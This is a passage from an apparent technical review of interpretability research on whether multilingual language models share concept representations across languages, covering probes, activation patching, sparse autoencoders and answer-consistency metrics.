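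That explanation is doubtful, because Qwen3-8B, from the same family, was one of the models in which directions transferred almost perfectly between languages, including Russian. The smaller Qwen3-4B may be worse at Russian, but a difference in method could also make a working direction fail. Building difference-in-means directions in Qwen3-4B from the same translated stories, at several layers, would help separate the two explanations.

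The axes for arousal, the quality that separates excited from calm emotions, were nearly at right angles between languages. But the arousal axis correlated only weakly with human judgments in English, at most 0.06 on one collection of emotion ratings and 0.18 on another. Its failure to transfer is therefore not evidence about whether the languages share the concept, as with the agreement probes that were at chance in their own language.

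### A vector for the task of naming emotions

High cosines can also be misleading. *Cross-lingual Functional Vectors for Emotion Detection in Large Language Models* (Xue, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compared emotion-related vectors from the same five languages Scherbakov and colleagues used. The cosines between languages were 0.94 to 0.96 in Qwen3-8B and 0.85 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B.

A function vector represents a task, in this case labelling the emotions in a sentence. To build one, Xue and colleagues gave the model prompts that each contained five labelled examples and a new sentence. For each of 20 selected attention heads, they averaged the output at the last token across these prompts, then summed the averages. Injecting the vector into the hidden states makes the model attempt the task without examples. Because the vector represents the task and not a scale from sadness to joy, ranking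 sentences along it would not order them by emotion.

The method also does not subtract a contrast, so anything that these heads produce at the end of every prompt stays in the vector and raises the cosine between languages. If the rest of each vector were unrelated, a common part about 4.4 times as long as the rest would be enough for a cosine of 0.95. The natural baseline is the cosine between vectors for two different tasks in one language. If that were 0.9, a cosine of 0.95 between languages would be little evidence that the vectors share anything specific to the task.

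The transfer results are more informative. In one test, Xue and colleagues made the task unclear by mixing the emotion labels in the prompt with irrelevant ones, such as colours and nations. They scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of correct labels the model finds with the share of its labels that are correct. Scores were averaged over the emotions and are given on a scale to 100. Without a vector, Qwen3-8B scored 0.6 on English sentences and 0 on Chinese ones. Vectors from any of the five languages raised these scores to between 45 and 50 for English and between 41 and 43 for Chinese. With clear prompts, the choice of source language changed the result by less than four points in every target language.

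The language of worked examples mattered much more. Without the vector, the score on English sentences was 66.6 with five English examples in the prompt and 51.8 with five Russian ones. Adding the vector to prompts with examples raised the score in 21 of the 25 language combinations, but by only 2.6 points on average. The vector therefore seems to convey which task to do, in a form that all five languages share. These results don't show that the model represents joy or fear alike in those languages.

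### Why the results differ, and where an ordering score is missing

| Study | What it compares | Cosine between languages | Transfer to another language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scherbakov and colleagues | 1,036 contrasts between a concept and its opposite | 0.95–0.96 (median) | AUROC 0.997–0.999 (median) |
| Radwan and colleagues | the main axis of variation among nine emotional states | 0.16–0.47 | chance in one model, better than English in another |
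| Xue and colleagues | vectors for the task of naming emotions | 0.85–0.96 | within four F1 points of the best source language, with clear prompts |

No study varied one factor at a time, so any explanation of this spread is partly a guess. Method is probably the largest factor, because the three kinds of vector would differ even within English. The choice of model mattered more in some studies than in others. Changing the model shifted the cosines of Scherbakov and colleagues by about 0.01 and those of Xue and colleagues by up to 0.1, while the valence axis worked in some models and failed in others.

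The choice of languages probably inflates the high figures, since English, German, Spanish, Russian and Mandarin are all well represented in training data. Yoo and colleagues' Swahili result and the agreement probes discussed earlier both suggest that directions may transfer less well to less common or more distant languages.

Scherbakov and colleagues report their results for languages as medians over all concepts, so the evidence on how types of concept differ is indirect. They do report which directions need the most text to settle. Directions for leadership styles needed little text in all three models, while those for honour and shame and for classical moral dilemmas needed more. Directions also needed more text when the two sides of the concept used similar words. Truthfulness against lying, loyalty against betrayal, and pursuing the intended goal against pursuing a proxy for it were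 all among the slowest 5% to settle. Developers would particularly want to monitor several of these concepts, but in a small sample of text their directions would look unstable across languages even if the model represented the concepts consistently.

None of the three studies computed an ordering score across languages. Scherbakov and colleagues used Spearman's rho to compare models, and their stories have no counterparts across languages because the generators wrote new ones for each. Their AUROC implies that an ordering score over both sides of a concept would be high, but it doesn't measure the order within each side. Radwan and colleagues made a similar comparison within English. When they rebuilt the axis from reworded stories, the positions of their test descriptions correlated with the original positions above 0.93 on average. The closest result across languages comes from *A Shared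 Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models*, where the ranking of problems by difficulty stays the same in translation.

The missing measurement would take little work. One could translate the 200 English stories about hiding an error into Russian, score both versions along the direction found in English, and compute the rank correlation between the two sets of scores. Correlating the original stories' scores with those of English paraphrases would give the noise ceiling, which is the highest correlation one could expect from the translations, given that rewording alone can change the ranking.

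## Does a high score show that the languages share one representation?

Suppose the profile scores of several hundred nouns average 0.9 between English and Swahili. The model may have one representation of each noun that it uses for both languages, but two separate representations could give the same score. English and Swahili texts describe the same world, in which a dog is more like a cat than like a stone, so a model could learn these relations separately from each language's texts. The relations would match even if the two sets of nouns occupied different directions in the hidden state.

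The difference matters to anyone who intervenes on a model. Changing a shared representation in English should also change the model's behaviour in Swahili, but if the languages have parallel representations, the same change could have no effect in Swahili, despite the high score.

Fu and colleagues found moderate agreement between languages whose word vectors were trained separately, which gives this objection some support. Two studies from 2026 examine the same question in language models.

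### Models trained on one language each

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, used the Goldfish models, small language models that were each trained on text in a single language. The models have the same design but separate vocabularies, weights and training texts. In the main analysis of nine languages, the non-English training texts contained at most 0.1% English.

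The researchers gave pairs of models the same sentences in translation and computed CKA between their hidden states. On one collection of translated sentences, CKA at the last layer averaged 0.78 over the 36 language pairs, compared with 0.17 when the sentences were paired at random. For individual words within the sentences, the figures were 0.38 and 0.03. CKA was higher for related languages (0.82 for English and German, 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic) and rose with the amount of training text. English and Swahili reached 0.82 at the middle layer, compared with 0.24 for random pairs. Five larger models from different research groups gave similar averages, 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for random pairs.

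CKA doesn't give the map from one set of states to the other, so Zhou and colleagues fitted several maps on about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair and tested them on about 1,000 others.

| Map between the two models | Correct translation retrieved | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 2.26 |
| Rotation or reflection (Procrustes) | 88.7% | 0.69 |
| Any linear map plus a shift | 81.4% | 0.44 |
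| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.46 |

The more flexible maps come closer to the target states on average, but they stretch some directions more than others, which may be why they retrieve fewer translations. When the candidates also included the 4,000 training sentences, retrieval with the rotation fell to 77.5%.

A lot of error remains after the rotation. If the unmapped states of two models are unrelated, their mean squared difference is at least the sum of their variances. The average variance is then at most 1.13, so the remaining error of 0.69 is at least 61% of the average variance. Retrieval still succeeds because a translation only has to be nearer than the other candidates. Zhou and colleagues found that the remaining error lay mostly outside the main directions of variation, so the models seem to represent the broad distinctions between sentences similarly but differ in the details.

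Since a rotation leaves profile scores unchanged, two models that share no weights could have fairly high ones, so the objection is correct about this score. But retrieval between such models fails almost completely without the rotation. Within a single multilingual model, it often works without one, as in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Joint training therefore seems to produce a common set of directions that separate training doesn't.

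### Patching between separate models

Similar relations don't guarantee that one model can use another's states. To test whether it can, Zhou and colleagues ran the English model on prompts about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is", and stored the hidden state at the last token of the country's name at every layer. They rotated these states with the maps they had already fitted. Then, while the German model processed the same prompt about a different country, they inserted the rotated states at every layer from a chosen starting point to the end. They counted a success if the German name of France's capital became more likely.

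| Source of the inserted state | Success rate across five target languages |
|---|---|
| The target model itself, reading about the first country | 76–98% |
| English model, rotated | 66–85% |
| Random vectors with realistic statistics | about 50% |
| English model, not rotated | below 50% |

For German, the rotated states succeeded in 85% of cases, against a ceiling of 98%. This is impressive because the researchers fitted the rotation on whole sentences, then applied it unchanged to single words in a different task. The rotation also did better than random vectors on six other kinds of fact, although the difference was within the margin of error for three of the seven kinds.

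However, the success criterion is lenient. The paper describes the patch as flipping the prediction, but a rise in the capital's probability from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 would also count. For each target language, the researchers also picked the starting layer that gave the best results for the rotated patch and the ceiling, so both scores are probably slightly too high. The experiment shows that some factual content transfers between models, but not that the German model would usually name the new capital.

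*Do Monolingual Language Models Learn Cross-Lingual Universal Conceptual Representations?* (2026) also uses the Goldfish models and finds similar patterns in CKA. But it patches states from one model into another without rotating them, and reports that they still move predictions towards the source's meaning, most strongly in the early and middle layers. This is hard to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' finding that unrotated patches did worse than random vectors. Finding the reason would require running both procedures on the same models and prompts. If unrotated patches do work, separately trained models share more than the relations between concepts, and the common directions in multilingual models would be less distinctive than they seem.

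### Changing the concept and keeping the language

Patching within one multilingual model is a more direct test of sharing. It grew out of a study by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), *Do Llamas Work in English?*, which applied a model's output layer to its intermediate hidden states, a technique called the logit lens. According to Dumas and colleagues, the intermediate states decoded to English words before words of the output language, even when neither the input nor the output was English. When a model translates French "citron" into Chinese, for example, its middle layers might decode to "lemon". This could mean that the model translates through English, or that it uses general concepts that lie close to English words. The logit lens can't distinguish between these explanations, because it reads the states without changing them.

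Dumas and colleagues, who include Wendler, changed the states. Each of their prompts gave five words with their translations, then a sixth word for the model to translate. They measured a concept's probability in the output language by adding up the probabilities of the first tokens of all its valid translations in a multilingual dictionary. For "shop" in French, for example, they included "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce".

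In the first experiment, one prompt asked Llama 2 7B to translate "book" from German into Italian, and another asked it to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. The researchers copied the hidden state at the last token of the first prompt into the second prompt, one layer at a time, for 200 pairs of prompts like these.

| Layer of the patch | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | the Chinese word for lemon |
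| 12–16 | Italian "limone" (lemon) |
| 17–31 | Italian "libro" (book) |

At layers 12 to 16, the patch changed the output language but not the concept. At the end of the prompt, then, the model settles which language to answer in before it settles which word to translate. (Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall that found the opposite order, so this may depend on the task.)

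They considered two explanations. In the first, the model represents concept and language independently, so it needs only one procedure per output language to turn the concept into a word. In the second, the representation of every concept depends on the input language, so the model needs a separate procedure for each pair of input and output languages.

Next, they changed the concept and kept the output language. They took the state at the last token of the German word for "book" and inserted it at the last token of the French word for "lemon", at a chosen layer and all later ones. They had to patch the later layers too because information about the word reaches the end of the prompt over several layers, and any unpatched layer would still supply "lemon". When the patch began at layer 15 or earlier, the model gave the Chinese word for "book" a high probability. This result fits both explanations,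 since a model with a procedure for every pair of languages could also translate from German to Chinese.

To separate them, the researchers averaged the states for "book" over five prompts with different input and output languages. If each state is the sum of a concept part and a language part,

average state = concept part + average of the language parts

and the concept survives intact. If concept and language are tied together, the average should be a confused mixture. In fact the average state produced the Chinese word for "book" with even higher probability than the state from a single prompt. Averaging over different example words with the languages held constant brought no such gain, so the improvement came from combining languages. The result also held for five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Aya 23 8B, which its developers trained specifically to be multilingual.

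Dumas and colleagues also tested the averaged states in a different task by inserting them into a prompt that asked for a dictionary definition. The resulting definitions were about as similar to real ones as those the model wrote when asked directly.

The averaging test has two weaknesses. First, Chinese was both the output language and one of the five input languages, so part of the average came from the Chinese word itself, and the model may simply have copied it. Second, separate representations need not interfere with one another. If the German, Dutch and Russian representations of "book" lay at right angles, the average would contain a weaker copy of each. A model that can translate from any of these languages could use all the copies, and each would lead to the same word. The test is therefore strong evidence against separate representations that interfere with one another, but weaker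 evidence against those that don't.

Still, a state from a German prompt worked in a French prompt without any rotation, and the model used it to write Chinese. A profile score can't show this kind of transfer. The evidence covers simple, mostly picturable nouns, and Dumas and colleagues say they did not test concepts specific to one language, such as German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

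### When sharing begins, and what a successful patch can hide

*When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) repeated the averaging test at 26 points during the training of EuroLLM-1.7B, a small model for mostly European languages. It used 256 pairs of nouns and required the model to produce the whole correct word. This is stricter than checking only the first token, which can be the same for "organ" and "organizer".

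They also excluded the target prompt's input and output languages from the average, so no Russian states went into it when the prompt asked for Russian. This addresses most of the concern about copying. The separation is less clean for Chinese output because the average still included Cantonese, which shares many written words with Mandarin.

For most language pairs, inserting the averaged state for a noun worked at least as well as asking the model to translate it directly, even early in training. Körner and colleagues conclude that shared concept spaces emerge early and then improve gradually. States from a prompt that only copied English words gave similar results throughout training. If the model had first learned a separate English representation and only later a shared one, the English states should have worked much earlier in training than the averaged ones, but they worked at most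 slightly earlier.

Sharing was uneven, though. Patching helped more when the output was English than when it was Chinese, and least when it was Russian, which had the smallest share of the training text. It also worked less well on rare nouns than on common ones, and for French and Spanish input it produced more errors on the rarest nouns than ordinary translation did.

Native speakers then checked the outputs, and their analysis shows that averaging sometimes raised the score without making the model better at translating. French "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model translated it as "avocado" without the patch and as "attorney", the expected answer, with the patch. The average included languages that have different words for the fruit and the profession, so the patch supplied information that the French word alone lacks. In other cases, the patch stopped the model from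 copying. For example, the model at first copied French "tour" unchanged into English, but gave "tower" after the patch. The same effects may explain part of the gain that Dumas and colleagues found.

When a patch failed, the wrong answer was more often a near miss, such as "dress" for "skirt", than an unrelated word. The averaged state may therefore carry a concept's general category even when it doesn't identify the exact noun, and counting only correct answers would not show this.

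Patching can also succeed without shared meaning, because a state taken from a late layer may already contain the answer, leaving the model only to output it. *Can you map it to English?*, which patches English states into prompts in other languages, adds a control patch to test whether the effect comes merely from producing the right answer token. It counts only the difference between the real patch and the control as evidence of shared meaning.

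### Shared features for grammar

Patching a whole hidden state doesn't show which part of it the languages share. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) looked for the shared parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned list. For example, one feature might be active whenever the text contains a plural noun.

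The researchers trained autoencoders on the middle layers of Llama 3 8B and Aya 23 8B, and probes for grammatical concepts such as gender, number and tense in 23 languages. For each probe, they found the 32 features that most influenced its output. Up to half of these were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that have grammatical gender. For comparison, the shared features of two different concepts overlapped by 14% on average.

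The researchers removed these features from the hidden states to see whether the probes depended on them. In Llama 3, removing all the features shared by at least two languages lowered the probes' accuracy to 61% on average. Removing only the most widely shared quarter lowered it almost as much, to 64%. So the probes relied mostly on a small set of features common to many languages.

But this shows which features the probes use, and the model may rely on different ones. The researchers also strengthened one feature at a time while Llama 3 translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. This often changed the tense, number or gender of the translation, and rarely affected the other two properties. For some concepts one feature was not enough, and some features with a large effect on a probe had little effect on the translation. The researchers also had to push features well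 beyond their normal range, which sometimes made the output meaningless.

The share of common features may be somewhat too high because the autoencoders were trained on mostly English text. They were unlikely to learn a feature that is active only in Turkish, so they would have to describe Turkish sentences mainly with features learned from English. Training the autoencoders on equal amounts of text in each language would show how much this affects the share.

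### Features that look shared but can't be exchanged

In *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, Bogdanov and Huang (2026) tested whether the languages use shared features in the same way. They had five models solve school mathematics problems in six languages and, for each model, kept only the problems it solved in all six. They trained two autoencoders at each of several layers. One learned only to reconstruct the hidden states. The other, the geometry-invariant autoencoder, also learned to give similar features to all solutions of the same problem, whatever the language.

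The test takes a hidden state from, say, the German solution and finds the features that are active in both the German and the French one. It replaces the German values of these features with the French ones, leaves everything else in the state as it was, and lets the model continue. If the features do the same job in both languages, the model's next-token probabilities should hardly change. Bogdanov and Huang measure the change by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities stay the same, and compute

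disruption per feature = (average KL between languages − average KL within a language) / average number of features exchanged

| Model | Active features shared between languages (plain autoencoder) | Average gain in CKA from the geometry-invariant one | Layers where it reduced disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11–62% | 0.19 | 11 of 11 |
| Qwen3-4B | 13–51% | 0.23 | 14 of 14 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4–6% | 0.57 | 7 of 17 |
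| Phi-3-mini | 1–17% | 0.24 | 7 of 20 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87–96% | 0.33 | 0 of 16 |

The geometry-invariant autoencoder raised CKA at nearly every layer, but it made features easier to exchange between languages at only 39 of the 78 layers. Llama had the largest gain in similarity, but its exchange results were mixed. In Gemma, exchanging features became more disruptive at every layer, although the languages already shared about nine tenths of their active features. Even with the plain autoencoder, exchanging Gemma's shared features at layer 15 changed the most likely next token in 63% of cases.

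This is good evidence that a feature can be active in two languages without its values being interchangeable, but weaker evidence against similarity scores computed on the hidden states themselves. The geometry-invariant autoencoder changes only the description of the states, not the model. The rise in CKA therefore reflects what the autoencoder learned to do, and there was no particular reason to expect the new features to function equivalently in the model.

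The disruption may also have causes other than language. The German and French solutions were written independently, so the same position in the two texts could belong to different steps of the reasoning. The comparison within a language doesn't correct for this, because each problem had only one solution in each language. Exchanging features between two different English solutions to the same problem would be a better baseline. The researchers also tested two kinds of deliberately wrong patch, one with values from another problem and one with shuffled values. The real exchange was less disruptive in 25 of 28 comparisons, so the shared features carry some information about the particular problem in both languages.

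### A shared space in which the numbers don't match

In real models, it is hard to know why two languages are aligned, because the languages share names, spellings and translated texts. Riemenschneider and Frank (2026) removed all three in *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* by training a one-layer transformer on arithmetic in two artificial languages. Each language had its own tokens for the numbers 0 to 112, and no text mixed the two.

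The arithmetic was modular, so numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 gives 2. Here the count starts again after 112. Models typically learn such sums by placing the numbers on circles and adding their angles.

Riemenschneider and Frank measured sharing in several ways. For each answer, they averaged the hidden states of all sums that give it and compared these averages between the languages by centred cosine. They also had the model solve a sum in one language and checked whether the most likely number token of the other language was the right answer, a test they call cross-readout. They then found the eight main directions in which the answers vary in each language and measured how much the spaces spanned by the two sets overlap.

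With addition alone, the space was almost the same in both languages. The overlap was 0.944, compared with about 0.21 for random directions. The model also depended on this common space, since removing the directions found in one language lowered accuracy in the other by 99 percentage points, while removing directions found in a separately trained model had almost no effect. But the representations of corresponding answers didn't match. Their average cosine was 0.015, and cross-readout was right 1.1% of the time, compared with 0.9% for guessing.

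This is because addition doesn't determine which number is which. Doubling every number in 2 + 3 = 5 gives 4 + 6 = 10, which is also true, so one language could put every number where the other puts its double and still add correctly. It could also move every number being added up by one and every answer up by two, which turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 3 + 4 = 7. There are 12,656 such relabellings in total, and nothing in the training data favours one over another.

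Moving every answer up by two keeps the answers at the same distances from one another around the circle, so every profile score would be 1. But reading an answer through the other language's vocabulary would always give a number that is wrong by two. Riemenschneider and Frank did not compute profile scores, and the languages in a trained model needn't differ in such a simple way. Still, the example shows that two languages can share a space and both give correct answers, and the relations between items can match perfectly, even when no item matches its counterpart in the other language.

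Learning other operations reduced the ambiguity. Subtraction identifies zero, because any number minus itself is zero. Taking the larger of two numbers identifies every number, because the answer depends on their order by size. For each version, Riemenschneider and Frank trained 20 models. They trained a classifier to recognise a particular answer in one language and tested it in the other, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

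| Operations learned | Overlap of the spaces | Cosine of matching answers | Cross-readout | Transfer: is the answer 0? | Transfer: is the answer 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.94 | 0.02 | 1% | 49% | 49% |
| Addition and subtraction | 0.86 | 0.04 | 1% | 81% | 52% |
| Addition and larger of two | 0.92 | 0.84 | 13% | 78% | 77% |

For subtraction, the average cosine is near zero, but it is 0.79 for the answer "0", the only answer whose classifier transfers. The match between individual answers predicts transfer well, while the overlap between the spaces hardly predicts it. Similar directions also don't guarantee that one language's states can be decoded with the other's vocabulary, since cross-readout was only 13% in a case where the cosine was 0.84.

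Natural languages should have much less of this ambiguity. Dogs, cats and stones take part in many relations, so it would be hard to swap two of them everywhere without contradicting something in the text. Riemenschneider and Frank expect the problem to remain for rare items and for languages with little training text, where the text contains too few relations to determine which items correspond. This fits Körner and colleagues' finding that patching works less well for rare nouns.

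The study also suggests testing full-size models by removing the directions along which German nouns vary and checking whether the model can still translate French nouns. If it can't, the two languages depend on the same directions, and the model is much less likely to hold parallel copies, which the averaging test of Dumas and colleagues couldn't rule out. Showing that the German "book" matches the French one would still require patching.

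### What a high score supports without an intervention

A high profile score is evidence that an item relates to the anchors similarly in both languages. It isn't evidence that the model has one representation of the item, because separately trained models have similar relations too. Two models, each trained on a different one of the two languages, would make a good baseline. If the multilingual model's profile scores are no higher than the scores between those two models, they aren't evidence of sharing.

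Whether a high ordering score shows a shared representation depends on which direction is used to rank the items. If each language has its own direction, two unconnected representations could also produce a high score. If the English direction ranks the Swahili items correctly, the languages must have something in common along that direction, since it would normally be meaningless in an unrelated space. Even then, the model may not use that direction when it produces Swahili text.

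Of the three scores, a high coordinate score is the hardest to explain by parallel representations. Two separately trained models have unrelated axes, so their coordinate scores should be close to zero after centring. If translations score high after centring and mismatched pairs score low, the two languages very probably encode the item partly in the same dimensions. But later layers may depend on the dimensions where the languages differ, and the features that Bogdanov and Huang exchanged show that shared dimensions needn't be interchangeable.

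None of the scores therefore shows that the model can use one language's state in place of the other's. *The Score Is Not the Structure* gives the same warning about any measured correspondence, whether between languages or between a model and the brain. To show that a representation is shared in this sense, researchers have to swap the states and observe the output.

A stability score that predicted the result of activation patching would save a lot of work. A non-exhaustive search of preprints found no study that tests whether an item's score predicts how well patching works for it. *Can you map it to English?* again comes closest, since it uses both activation patching and an alignment measure for single questions.

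The nouns that Körner and colleagues used would suit such a test. One could compute a profile score and a centred coordinate score for each noun, then check whether the nouns with low scores are the ones the model fails to produce after a patch. The analysis would have to control for word frequency, token count, and whether the model can translate the noun without a patch.

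## Do stable representations go with consistent answers?

Researchers can ask a model the same question in English and Swahili, rank the possible answers by the probability the model gives them, and compare the two rankings. Agreement between the rankings isn't by itself evidence about the model's hidden states. Suppose a model answers 95% of multiple-choice questions correctly in each language. Even if its errors in the two languages were unrelated, it would give the same answer to at least 90% of the questions (0.95 × 0.95), because each question has only one right answer. Two separate models, each trained on one of the languages, could agree just as often.

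Different answers don't show that the representations differ, either. A model could rank animals by danger in the same order in both languages and still warn people about dogs only in English, because its threshold for giving a warning is lower there.

Output rankings are useful because they show which internal differences affect the model's answers. Researchers can also collect answers from closed models such as Claude, whose hidden states they can't inspect.

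### Comparing ranked answers

In *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025) rank the options of each multiple-choice question by probability, join the ranks for all questions into one list per language, and compute Spearman's rho between the lists. Since every question contributes the same set of ranks, the result equals the average of the rho values for the individual questions.

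Rho gives the order of the rejected options as much weight as the choice of the best one. RankC, which Qi, Fernández and Bisazza introduced in 2023, gives most of the weight to the top of the ranking. For a question with N options, let P@j be the share of the top j options in one language that are also among the top j in the other. Then

RankC = Σ wⱼ · P@j, where wⱼ = e^(N−j) / Σ e^(N−k)

The first sum runs over j and the second over k, both from 1 to N. The score for a set of questions is the average of the scores for the individual questions. With four options, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03.

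Suppose the question is which animal barks, and the model's English order is dog, wolf, cat, horse. Here are two possible Swahili orders, translated into English:

| Order in Swahili | Rho | P@1, P@2, P@3, P@4 | RankC |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolf, dog, cat, horse | 0.8 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.36 |
| dog, horse, cat, wolf | 0.2 | 1, 0.5, 0.67, 1 | 0.85 |

Rho is higher in the first row, although the model answers "wolf" in Swahili and "dog" in English. RankC is higher in the second row, where the two answers are the same.

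RankC's chance level, its average for random orders, is 0.38 with four options, 0.31 with five and 0.16 with ten, whereas rho's is zero. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, report average RankC scores of 0.61 to 0.76 for five models on four-option exam questions in 12 languages. On factual statements, where the number of candidate answers varies, the same models score 0.39 to 0.42 between English and other languages. Part of this gap may reflect a lower chance level for the factual statements.

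A bias that a model shows in every language can raise either measure. Lim and colleagues have the models answer with a letter, so a weak model that tends to pick "A" in every language will look consistent even if its answers don't depend on the questions. Putting the options in a different order in each language would remove this effect.

Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *What if I ask in alia lingua?*, correct for agreement that follows from accuracy alone. Their measure is

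κp = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)/(C − 1), where p₁ and p₂ are the average probabilities of the right answer in the two languages and C is the number of options. With four options, the expected agreement for the model that is right 95% of the time is 0.903. If that model is certain of every answer and gives the same answer in both languages 92% of the time, κp is only 0.17.

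### Same priorities, different severity

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, found an order that stays stable while the level changes. They gave nine language models 847 moral dilemmas from an English-language internet forum and 1,048 adapted from a Chinese benchmark, and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. The models judged the dilemmas in four conditions, with the story in English or Chinese and the model's written reasoning in English or Chinese.

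For each model and condition, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from seven moral considerations, such as harm, equality and loyalty. Each coefficient measures how strongly a consideration pushes the model towards a harsh verdict. The order of the coefficients was similar across conditions, with a mean rho of 0.88 and no value below 0.82. With seven coefficients, a rho of 0.88 corresponds to about three swaps between neighbours in the ranking.

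The severity of the verdicts changed more. Models tended to be more lenient when both the story and the reasoning were in Chinese. Changing the reasoning language moved the share of harsh verdicts by about 7 percentage points on average, and changing the story language moved it by about 3.5. Li and colleagues conclude that the models keep their moral priorities and change only how harshly they judge.

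This conclusion holds better for the priorities than for individual dilemmas. If only the severity changed, the dilemmas would keep their order and only those near the threshold would get a different verdict. Claude's share of harsh verdicts moved by less than 3 points on average when either language changed, so a change in severity alone could alter at most about 6% of its verdicts across the four conditions. But up to 19% changed, so many verdicts must have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out in the total. Repeating each condition would show how many of these changes are variation between runs.

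The coefficients are more stable than the verdicts, perhaps because they summarise hundreds of dilemmas. Similarly, averages over semantic domains were more stable than scores for single words. Li and colleagues also stress that their evidence concerns behaviour, not internal computation.

In *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, the order of the items also often changes between languages. Six models played a hiring manager and rated a newly hired candidate on a personality questionnaire, knowing only the candidate's sex. For the rankings of the 16 emotionality items in four languages, the mean rho was 0.436, and the averages for individual models ranged from 0.132 to 0.603. With only 16 items, chance can affect these correlations considerably.

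Claude's results show that the overall level and the order of the items can change separately. The overall gap between women and men was 1.49 standard deviations in English and 1.72 in Japanese, and the items stayed in much the same order (rho = 0.827). In Korean the gap was 2.04, but the order was much less similar to the English one (rho = 0.255).

Claude's gap between women and men in emotionality is larger in Korean than in English. Such a difference might be appropriate if it matched a difference between speakers of the two languages, but in the human data that the audit uses for comparison, the gap is smaller in Korea (0.41 standard deviations) than in the United States (0.98). The comparison is rough because the people rated themselves and the models rated a stranger.

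### Which test questions keep their order

Dhar and colleagues examined the questions themselves. In the fullest version of their analysis, the probability that a model answers a question correctly is

P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability, b the question's difficulty, a how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and c the chance that a very weak model gets it right. The next table shows how well the order of the questions by each parameter agrees across languages.

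| Parameter | Mean rho, maths questions in 11 languages | Mean rho, exam questions in 7 languages | Mean deviation of rank among 250 maths questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty (b) | 0.47 | 0.51 | 49.9 |
| Guessing (c) | 0.35 | 0.36 | 56.3 |
| Sharpness (a) | 0.10 | about 0.10 | 67.1 |

The order of the questions by sharpness is barely more stable than chance, which would give a mean deviation of about 70. Noise probably isn't the main cause of this instability, because estimates from separate halves of the models agreed well within each language. Difficulty was more stable for science questions than for questions in subjects such as business and the humanities.

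Dhar and colleagues also tested which questions were harder or easier in a language than its overall difference in difficulty from English would predict. On average, 48% of the maths questions they tested and 32% of the exam questions had shifted significantly. They did not test the most stable quarter of the questions, which they used as a reference. If none of those shifted, about 36% of all maths questions and 24% of all exam questions did.

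These results can't show how any one model represents a question. If a question is unusually hard in Swahili for a hundred models, a poor translation is one likely explanation. Researchers can use the results to find such questions, then check or remove them before testing whether a low profile score predicts inconsistent answers.

### Studies that measure both hidden states and answers

Lim and colleagues examined answer consistency alongside the language a model seems to work in internally. They used three Gemma 2 and three Qwen 2.5 models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters. They applied the logit lens at intermediate layers and took the ratio of the probability of the answers in the question's language to that of their English translations. The larger models tended to favour the question's language more.

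For each model, the researchers then calculated the correlation across languages between the logarithm of this ratio and answer consistency. A negative correlation means answers tended to be less consistent in languages where the model relied less on English.

| Model | Exam questions, 15 languages | Commonsense questions, 10 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | −0.9 | −1.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.5 | 0.0 |
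| Gemma 2 27B | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.6 | −0.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Most of these correlations are negative, but they come from few languages, so one or two unusual languages can change them a lot. On a reading test in 122 languages, the three Qwen models had correlations of only −0.4, −0.2 and 0.0.

Lim and colleagues take the results as evidence that models answer more consistently when they work in a shared space close to English. But the ratio measures which language's words the hidden states decode to, not whether "dog" and "mbwa" have similar vectors. Tokenisation could also contribute to the results, because the researchers normalise each probability by the answer's length in tokens, and the later tokens of a word split into many pieces are easy to predict. Words in languages with little training text are often split this way, so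 these languages could have both a high ratio and inconsistent answers even if the ratio didn't affect the answers.

Mishra and colleagues measured similarity between vectors more directly in Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by taking the cosine between the last-token hidden states of translated sentences and subtracting the cosine for mismatched sentences. They also computed κp for 20 languages from 13,844 exam questions per language. Language pairs with a higher κp tended to have more similar hidden states.

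The sentences and the exam questions came from different datasets, so the relation is between languages, not individual items. The amount of training text could explain it, because a model trained on more text in a language may both answer better in that language and align it better with others. In the same study, different models agreed more in languages with more Wikipedia articles (a correlation of 0.92). Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their correlations don't establish causes.

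These two studies seem to differ on whether larger models answer more consistently. Mishra and colleagues found a correlation of 0.79 between model size and κp across eight models, while Lim and colleagues report that consistency improved little compared with accuracy as models grew. The choice of measure may matter, because rho is affected by changes in the ranking of options the model did not choose.

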